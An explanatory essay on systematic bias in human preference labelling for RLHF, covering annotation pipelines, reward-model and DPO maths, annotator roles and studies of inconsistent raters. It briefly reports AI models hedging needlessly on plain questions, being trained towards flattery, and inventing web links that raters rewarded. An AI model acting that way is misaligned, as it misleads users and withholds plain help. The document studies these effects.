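# Systematic bias in human preference labelling, and what disclosure about annotation can show

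## How preference labels are made and used

Preference labelling is paid work in which people compare answers from an AI model and record which is better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train later versions on those records. In its first stage of training, a model only learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and afterwards it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including abuse and falsehoods. Developers want an assistant that is helpful, accurate and safe, but nobody knows how to express those qualities as a formula for a computer to maximise. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, so developers collect people's choices and train on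 those.

A preference label is the record of one such choice, and an annotator is a person paid to make it. The best-known way of training on the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) breaks it into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators rank a model's outputs. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any given output. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

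Random mistakes by annotators largely cancel out once there are enough labels. Systematic bias does not, because it pushes labels in one direction, away from what the developer meant them to capture. It has three suspected sources. The instructions may lead annotators to reward the wrong thing, or leave them to settle hard cases by the same mistaken rule of thumb. Recruitment may produce a workforce whose tastes and knowledge differ from those of the model's users. Pay and working conditions may discourage annotators from reading carefully or from disagreeing with the answer a checker expects.

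### From a prompt to a row of data

Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic was using feedback from about 1,000 software engineers to improve its programming tool, Claude Code. A data company, Snorkel AI, ran the project under the name Marlin. Reporters saw its guidelines and spoke to people doing the work.

An annotator on Marlin first picked a code repository from a list of thousands and set up a change to it, such as a new feature or a bug fix. The annotator then wrote a prompt for the model. In one prompt, an annotator asked for a tidier way of storing information about how a program had run, without changing what the program did. The annotator received two versions of the code, chose the better one, and wrote follow-up prompts to test how the models handled a longer conversation.

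Guidelines define what counts as "better" through written instructions on what annotators should reward and how they should settle hard cases. On a security task, the Marlin instructions named "correctness, security, reliability, and maintainability", and required a fix that blocked malicious commands while still allowing every legitimate option. A list of four criteria does not determine which should take priority when one answer is safer and the other is easier to maintain. Guidelines grow long because their writers try to settle such conflicts in advance, and Lambert describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

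Annotators usually record their choice as a point on a scale. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has no midpoint. In that work and others, the developer then discarded the strength of the preference and kept only which response the annotator preferred.

Next comes a quality check. On Marlin, Snorkel had an approval layer, and some submissions went back and forth before they passed. Two other checks are common. A gold question is an item with an answer fixed in advance, which the project's managers mix into the ordinary work to see whether an annotator gives the expected reply. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same item the same label, usually with a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the standard measures,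 is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by luck. Two people who each pick the first answer half the time would agree on half the items by luck alone, so if they in fact agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. Gold questions measure closeness to whoever wrote the key, and agreement measures closeness to other annotators. Neither is a direct measure of whether the label is right.

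*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual format for preference data, in which each training example contains only a prompt, two responses, and a 0 or 1 showing which response won. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, in which case the label still records which was less wrong.

### From labels to a trained model

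The reward model has to turn a great many one-off choices into a single scale. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The score of answer $y$ to a prompt is $r(y)$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

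To fit the model, the developer adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices more probable. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$ over the rows, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose annotators see many pairs that differ only in that one answer flatters the user, and they pick the flattering answer 60% of the time. In the best fit, the flattering answer scores higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. The formula doesn't include the reasons for the choices, so those 0.41 points count as quality.

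In the last step the model under training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A policy that chases the score without limit can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the objective in this form:

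$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the exact solution to this objective, each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the flattering answer's 0.41-point lead raises its odds against the plain answer by a factor of 1.5, which matches the 60:40 split in the labels. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but a slight preference among annotators can still become a strong tendency in the model, depending on $\beta$, which the annotators don't choose.

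Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets by without a reward model. It starts from the same solution and turns it around. The reward of an answer must equal $\beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss with no separate reward in it:

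$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer trains the policy directly on the preference labels, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. This makes training much simpler but does not correct bias in the labels, so Coyne extends almost all of his analysis of annotation to DPO.

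Developers repeat the cycle because labels are most useful when they compare answers from the current family of models. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and supplier spend the first weeks on calibration, narrowing down what they want, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A dataset may therefore have been labelled under several successive versions of the guidelines.

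### Who knows what along the chain

Anthropic dealt with the Marlin engineers through Snorkel, which hired them as contractors. A company that recruits and manages annotators for a developer, as Snorkel did, is called a vendor. Annotators sign up, receive tasks and submit their work on a website called a platform, which may be separate from the vendor or run by it. CWA, a union that represents communications workers, describes long chains of suppliers and online platforms between the big technology companies and the people who do the work. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical document it published with those models in 2026, that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for tasks including "preference selection". Anthropic does not name the platforms in that passage.

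The developer knows which models produced the answers, what it will do with the labels, and whether the last batch of labels improved anything. The developer and the vendor agree on the guidelines. The vendor knows who the annotators are and how it recruited them. The annotator often knows little beyond the task on the screen.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese translation of a report by the journalist Josh Dzieza, follows one annotator under the pseudonym Katya. An advertisement for copywriting work from a firm called Crossing Hurdles led her to the vendor Mercor, where an AI interviewed her. She then joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, which other workers reviewed. Managers called the developer only "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. Such secrecy is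 ordinary at Mercor, where contractors work under heavy non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

Information about annotators may pass more freely in the other direction, to vendors and their clients. Katya had to install monitoring software. Plaintiffs in lawsuits documented by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. These allegations concern only one vendor.

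Some of this ignorance is good method. The Marlin annotators did not know which versions of the model they were judging, so they could not favour the new one. Ignorance of the purpose is harder to defend. Katya's work on her second Mercor project included judging whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate in conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. A tone that suits a learner may not suit a native speaker, and an annotator who has to guess who the users are may make the same wrong guess every time.

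### Human labels in 2026

Developers now have several ways to score an answer without asking a person to compare it with another. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result by comparing it with a known solution or running tests, and training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparison, sometimes following a fixed set of written principles. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a language model checks the answer against each one. The reward is then the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

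Rubrics have brought many professionals into annotation work. According to 凤凰网, the industry had begun to worry that chatbots trained on people's ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable. Software was the exception, because code either runs or fails. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work in their fields good. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. It also notes that researchers commonly assume rubrics generated from reference answers are about as informative as those written by experts. If they are right, there will be less need for people to write rubrics.

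Human comparison is still used even for code, the field best supplied with automatic checks. Marlin, which dealt with code, was running in June 2026. A test can establish that a program works, but whether another engineer will find it easy to maintain is still a matter of judgement. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that, in general, a checkable answer does not settle what else to reward, such as style or length. It is hard to say how much of the work humans still do. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and open human data is scarce. Spending figures help little. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but that covers data work of every kind.

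Preference labels from one method can also be used to train another. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict matches the preference label in the dataset. Any bias in those labels therefore affects which rubrics are rewarded.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a limited amount of human labelling to help curate a large preference dataset. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and trained their reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, annotators checked pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI assistants, and had to search the web when a task depended on facts, but they had to make the final judgement themselves. The team called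 these labels "gold". Language models produced a larger set of "silver" labels, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each failure, they looked for up to eight similar pairs and had the language models label those too. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage processed tens of millions of pairs without human annotators.

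The best of the team's eight reward models beat every earlier open one on all seven benchmarks, and when the team removed parts of the procedure, they found that the human annotation was important. But the design also gives the annotators' judgement unusual influence, because their labels serve both as the examples the language models imitate and as the test the reward model has to pass. If the annotators share a bias, the silver labels are likely to pick it up, and the gold labels would not expose it because they have the same bias.

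## What a preference label is supposed to measure

Calling a set of labels biased means that they depart from a target, the judgement that the developer wants them to capture, so nobody can check the claim until the target is specified. In the earlier example, annotators pick a flattering answer over a plain one 60% of the time. That rate may be exactly right if the developer wants to know which answers people enjoy, but if the developer has a policy against flattery, every choice of the flattering answer is an error in the same direction.

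Published work on RLHF often doesn't say what preference labels are supposed to measure. Coyne finds three different ideas of the annotator's role in this work, and argues that each calls for different people, questions and checks.

### Three roles for annotators

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for the system's designers. The designers cannot judge a hundred thousand answers themselves, so they hire people to judge as they would. An annotator who disagrees with the designers is mistaken by definition, and they have no reason not to overrule her.

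In the evidence role, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know. This may be a plain fact, such as whether the drug dose in an answer is correct, or a fact about other people, such as whether most of a community would find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore such labels merely because they would have judged differently discard evidence. They need annotators with medical knowledge to check the dose. To find out how the community would react to the joke, they need either a cross-section of its members or people who are unusually good at predicting what their neighbours think.

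In the authority role, annotators' choices bind the designers because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator has no such authority, but he thinks a group could acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to follow its choices. One worry is that the developer still writes the questions and pays the annotators. Coyne answers that governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance from them. The comparison holds only if the company does the same, and a company that can quietly discard labels has given up little control.

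| What the labels should capture | Whom to select | How to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement (extension) | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' gold questions; agreement between annotators | Majority verdict |
| A fact (evidence) | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement between annotators | Majority verdict |
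| The public's views (evidence) | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| The public's decision (authority) | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

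Agreement between annotators is a useful check when a question has one right answer, because people who know the answer will all give it. When labels are meant to measure the opinion of a divided public, a 60:40 split is itself the result, and a manager who removes annotators for disagreeing with the rest erases that split from the data.

The same goes for majority votes. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, so voting helps when the question has a correct answer. But if 60% of the public prefers the flattering answer, voting exaggerates that preference. A developer who trains on single choices gets the reward gap of 0.41 points worked out earlier. If the developer instead asks eleven people about each pair and keeps only the majority verdict, the flattering answer wins about 75% of the pairs and the gap grows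 to about 1.12 points. The majority vote has biased the estimate of public opinion, which is still split 60 to 40.

Some roles can be combined. If designers want, as a matter of policy, whatever the community finds acceptable, then extension means recruiting people who know the community rather than people who think like designers. Coyne's example of evidence combined with authority is the jury, whose verdict carries weight both because jurors tend to find the truth and because the court chose them at random. Extension and authority are incompatible, because a group cannot speak for the public if the designers remove the members who disagree with them.

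### A pool that leans one way

Suppose a developer asks annotators which of two answers about a disputed tax is better. The public is split evenly between two parties, Blue and Red, but 70% of the annotators support Blue and 30% support Red. Answer A is preferred by 80% of Blue supporters and 30% of Red supporters. As a result, 65% of these annotators prefer A, compared with 55% in a representative sample.

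If the labels are evidence of public opinion, the pool has a bias of ten percentage points. A developer who knows each annotator's party can weight the two groups equally and recover 55%, if the Blue and Red supporters in the pool resemble those outside it.

On the authority view, the pool's lean is also a defect, but for a different reason. Coyne holds that the pool's only claim to authority is that it represents the public, so an unrepresentative pool lacks that claim even if its labels come out at 55%. Reweighting corrects the estimate, but it is much less clear that it gives the pool authority.

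Under extension, Coyne considers worries about representation "simply misplaced", and he would expect a good pool to resemble the designers. Bias is measured by how far the labels depart from the designers' judgement, so a pool that shares the designers' leanings is not biased on a question where they want the model to reflect their own view. But many developers want their models to be even-handed. If that is the policy, annotators who let their politics affect their labels are departing from it, even if the designers vote the same way.

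The tax question has no factual answer, so we need a different example to consider labels as evidence about facts. Suppose one of the answers names the wrong winner of the 2020 US presidential election. The annotators' political lean now matters only if it leads them to accept the error. Balancing the pool would not solve this, since an evenly divided pool might be wrong half the time. Coyne does see a reason to want variety here. People in different positions notice different harms, so a pool of similar people may miss some of them even when everyone in it is careful.

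Coyne would give political controversies to annotators with authority, including whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 election or decline to answer. He says the fact is settled, but refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A developer could reasonably object that this is a matter of product policy. Coyne grants that companies have an interest in how their models speak, though he gives it most weight in matters of style. Until the developer says which role annotators have, two critics can agree on the facts about a lopsided annotator pool and still disagree about whether it is biased.

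### InstructGPT and the researchers' preferences

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came close to pure extension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues, describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and chose them with a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with the researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded with a soft cut-off at six out of seven, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

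Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what each customer wanted. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all reflecting one person's judgement. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The researchers wrote the instructions, revised them as the project went on, and settled hard cases in a shared chat room.

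Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank about whose preferences the model learned. They list the contractors, as well as the customers, most of whom came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. They also include themselves, writing that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

OpenAI gave its contractors different priorities for training and evaluation. When they labelled training data, the instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The final evaluation reversed this order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about". Training the model to refuse would have meant deciding which requests it should refuse, and the researchers left that for later work. If a user asks for something harmful, and one output complies while the other declines, a contractor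 following the instructions would prefer the compliant output in training and the refusal in evaluation. The training labels therefore lean towards compliance by the evaluation's standard, even though the contractors did what OpenAI asked.

The evaluation instructions also let contractors choose a much more helpful output if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, contractors should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Their answers reflect their own preferences, although the project set out to record the researchers' preferences.

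The contractors OpenAI screened to produce the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate, unscreened group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently did not make the contractors' labels more uniform. It may still have brought them closer to the labels the researchers would give, which is necessary for extending the researchers' judgment to more data, but agreement among contractors doesn't measure that.

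Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT sometimes hedged unnecessarily because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. It hedged even on questions with a plain answer, such as what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. If they were right about the cause, the labels consistently favoured hedging more than the designers wanted, which is bias even under extension, where labels are supposed to reflect the designers' wishes.

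### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, because they wanted to test a training method, not define good behaviour.

Workers held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn they saw two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. On the helpfulness task they chose the more helpful and honest reply. On a separate red-teaming task, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. The first batch had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance at predicting the other. A cautious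 refusal can be better by one standard and worse by the other, so a label means little unless the reader knows which question the worker was answering.

Anthropic recruited the workers on Upwork and on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, where it invited people in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification. Early on, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They banned a few for very poor work but did not filter anyone on agreement. They later found that workers and Anthropic researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.26.

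The researchers had reasons for not using the usual checks. Gold questions did not suit free conversation with models that changed from week to week. The team tried having workers rate one another's conversations, but workers who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because their choices were harder. Filtering by agreement would have penalised some of the workers the researchers most valued.

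An appendix shows that the workers had less freedom than the paper's introduction suggests. The researchers discussed hard cases daily on Slack with a chosen group of about 30 workers. On an expanded instruction page, they gave sample replies with verdicts such as "This is a terrible response", and wrote that the assistant should always be polite and friendly and should decline highly inappropriate requests. They also told workers to check specific claims and to distrust web links, because the model invented websites. Workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work. Bias is easy to prove here because the researchers had named honest answers as the target, and the workers' choices missed it in a consistent direction.

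Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's data as evidence, but the Anthropic case is less clear than he suggests. Anthropic's researchers declined to say what "helpful" means, so they did not specify what the labels are evidence of. They hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", but about 20 people supplied most of the early data, and each choice was made by the person having the conversation. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers is just as hard to interpret. Under extension it would be a bad result. If the labels were meant as evidence of public opinion, it would not indicate a problem, because the researchers are not a sample of the public. The workers are not a sample of the public either. Neither company's published survey of its workers includes a question about politics, so readers cannot tell from the two papers whether either group of workers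 leaned politically.

Coyne also finds several kinds of smaller fault in the two protocols. Self-defeat means that parts of a protocol work against each other. OpenAI selected people for agreeing with its researchers, but also for their own sense of what various groups find offensive. Anthropic relied on its workers' independent judgement, then made it less independent by giving them advice over Slack. Fragmentation occurs when instructions don't specify the annotators' role. OpenAI's contractors had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and one might apply company policy, another her own values, and a third her guess at public opinion. The resulting dataset has no single target, so no single measure of bias will fit it. Misattribution occurs when a developer describes the labels as the judgement of experts or of the public but steers them towards its own. The developer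 then appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people who had little say in it.

He proposes splitting annotation into separate qualities, each with its own procedure: extension for tone, expert evidence for accuracy, and a representative sample for offensiveness. He admits that somebody must still decide how much each quality counts. Anthropic took one step towards such a split within the year. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), it trained its initial models on human labels for helpfulness alone. For harmlessness, a language model compared replies using written principles, so the target no longer depended on what a worker took "harmful" to mean.

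### When there may be no preference to record

All three roles assume that the annotator has a judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no judgement, or have one that would change if they were asked again. They take three ideas from research on surveys and decision-making.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. Respondents without a view answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score, and they react differently to a 90% survival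 rate and a 10% mortality rate. Measurement non-invariance means that one question measures different things in different people. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, comforting to another and practical to someone else. Each may use the word consistently, so a difference in what they mean by it can look like a difference in taste.

An annotator with no view may pick at random, which adds random error but not bias, or may always pick the longer answer, which does add bias. Such non-attitudes do the most harm when something in the task influences which answer the annotator picks.

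How much it matters whether annotators already have a preference also depends on their role. An annotator who applies company policy or checks a dose doesn't need one, but she does need to give the same verdict if asked twice. A developer that wants to record public opinion has a more serious problem if the public has not formed an opinion. It matters less when annotators are given the authority to decide, since legislators often make up their minds during a debate and their votes are still considered valid.

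Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotation responses into four types and recommend a treatment for each. Developers should discard or downweight non-attitudes. For constructed preferences, they should ask better questions and interpret the answers with caution. For measurement artefacts, which occur when an annotator misreads the task or isn't paying attention, they should repair the task or screen the annotators. That leaves genuine preferences, including some that have not fully settled, as the proper material for training.

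The evidence comes from two public datasets, PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello", a friendly offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms annotator rated two requests for help with forcing up a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0. Across PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent annotators did. Leaving out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

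### How much the inconsistencies show

The "Hello" case comes from a small sample. Ghafouri and colleagues began with 136 pairs of PRISM ratings in which one person had scored near-duplicate exchanges at least 15 points apart. Requiring identical prompts and replies left 65 pairs, and also requiring the replies to come from the same model left 44. Because every pair was selected for being inconsistent, the sample cannot show how common inconsistency is. The paper's wider counts do not establish that either. It reports inconsistency in 20% of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM, but an appendix using a wider pool and the same similarity threshold reports it in 55% of about 44,000.

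The 44 cases were matched on the message, the reply and the model, but not on the conversation that came before. That hardly matters for "Hello", but it may matter when the user thanks the model for helpful advice, since the advice could have been good on one occasion and bad on the other.

The researchers themselves classified the cases as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. But one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the result follows almost directly from the definition. They acknowledge that the coding was interpretive and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

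The reactor prompts have a different weakness, which is that the two requests are similar but not identical. One is about raising reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which sounds a little more like engineering. Among the 91 people who rated both, the version with the alarms averaged 79.6 and the other 64.7. In the two other pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, the averages differed by about one point or less. The wording may have pushed many raters the same way, which would make this a good example of systematic bias, or the raters may have noticed a real difference between the requests. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell whether that decision was right.

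The 13-point gap rests on a measure that has little to do with repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{ratings by } a \text{ within } t)}{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Var}(\text{ratings by } a \text{ in random sets of equal size})]}$$

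A low value means that the person's ratings vary less within the theme than across prompts in general. However, some prompts within a theme are worse than others. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from innocent to dangerous. An annotator who notices this and rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 gets a high score for inconsistency, while one who rates all five 90 gets zero.

That would be enough to make strict annotators look steady. Themes may add to the effect, because when nearly everyone finds nearly everything in a theme severe, as with harm to children, ratings will be high and tightly bunched whatever the annotators are like. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes account for more of the variation in the measure than differences between annotators do. The average annotator also scores below 1. Under the paper's interpretation, this indicates structured preferences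 rather than random answers.

The figure of 18.6% has the same problems. It comes from simulations that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. The filter removed everyone above the median, which is half the annotators and not just a few erratic ones. According to an appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. With panels of five, removing any half of the annotators would flip some close verdicts. Comparing these results with those from randomly chosen halves would show how many of the flips are related to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

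Consistency is necessary for a valid preference label but not sufficient, because an annotator can consistently apply a private reading of "helpful". A Mechanical Turk worker who always rewards invented web links would pass any test that repeats the same items. So even if more consistent annotators do rate prompts as more harmful, that does not make the higher ratings correct.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simplest rival explanation, that annotators were not paying attention. They report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which random lapses would not explain. They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, and that the annotators did not divide into a good group and a bad one.

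These replies are evidence against the idea that a few careless people caused the problem. They are weaker evidence against ordinary lapses by everybody, because attention probably varies with content too, and a tired annotator is likely to rate a greeting without much thought. In four of the nine PRISM examples that the paper prints, one of the conflicting scores is exactly 50. If the rating scale started at its midpoint, a skipped item would have that score.

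Applying findings from these datasets to RLHF also requires care, because both datasets consist of scores, while most preference labels are choices between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between concrete outputs is sometimes the more direct task, and that people probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The 2022 protocols also gave annotators some way to signal that they had no preference. OpenAI encouraged ties and dropped them before training, and Anthropic discarded every comparison in which the worker had marked the weakest available preference. These options work only for people who recognise that they have no view, and someone who rates the same greeting at 10 one day and 100 another has not used the middle of the scale to indicate that.

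Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a cheap, direct test in which each annotator sees 5 to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. In their worked example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. With 15 to 20 repeats per person, a developer could identify annotators who answer more or less at random. The test would not distinguish annotators who have no opinion from those whose opinions are unstable, and it would miss anyone who makes the same mistake each time.

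## Why shared errors survive averaging

When many annotators make the same mistake, collecting more labels does not remove it. A short calculation explains why.

Take two answers that annotators would normally choose equally often, so that the first wins with probability $p_0 = 0.5$. Now suppose that a share $f$ of the labels comes from people working under some condition that raises the first answer's chances by $\delta$. An ambiguous line in the guidelines could do this. The average over all the labels is

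$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

The result does not depend on the number of labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this formula to explore their hypothesis that sustained distress changes what annotators reward, but the arithmetic is the same for any shared cause. If the cause affects a fifth of the labels ($f = 0.2$) and adds 15 percentage points ($\delta = 0.15$), the average rises by 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53.

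More labels shrink the random error around 0.53 but do not remove the shift. With 100 labels, the standard error (the typical size of that random error) is about 0.05, which is large enough to hide the shift. With 10,000 labels it is 0.005, and with a million it is 0.0005.

### From the labels to the model

If annotators split 53 to 47 between two answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the favoured answer higher by $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. With a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training then multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{0.12/0.1} = e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$. A starting model that wrote the two answers equally often would end up writing the favoured one 77% of the time.

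The same three-point increase has a larger effect when annotators already favour the answer. Going from 0.80 to 0.83 widens the reward gap by about 0.20, which multiplies the odds by about 7.3.

These values of $f$, $\delta$ and the penalty are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that the size of the effect in real systems has yet to be measured. Their calculation also assumes that the reward model fits the shifted probabilities exactly and that training reaches its optimum. $\delta$ can also vary between prompts, so a condition that changes how people judge conversations about grief might have no effect on how they judge code.

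### Correlation is a separate problem

Annotators who share an office, a trainer or a schedule may make similar choices, and this reduces how much each extra label tells the developer. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the Kish design effect, which for clusters of equal size is

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in a cluster and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if two people from the same cluster are no more alike than two people from different clusters, and 1 if people from the same cluster always match. Dividing the number of annotators by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent annotators who would supply as much information. With clusters of 200 and $\rho = 0.1$, $D$ is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators giving one label each supply about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

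The average shift is still 0.03, because $f\delta$ does not depend on $\rho$. But the standard error rises from about 0.016 to about 0.072, so the shift is much harder to detect.

Hiring more people into the same clusters barely helps. With five clusters and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50, however many people are in each cluster. The developer needs more clusters, working under different conditions.

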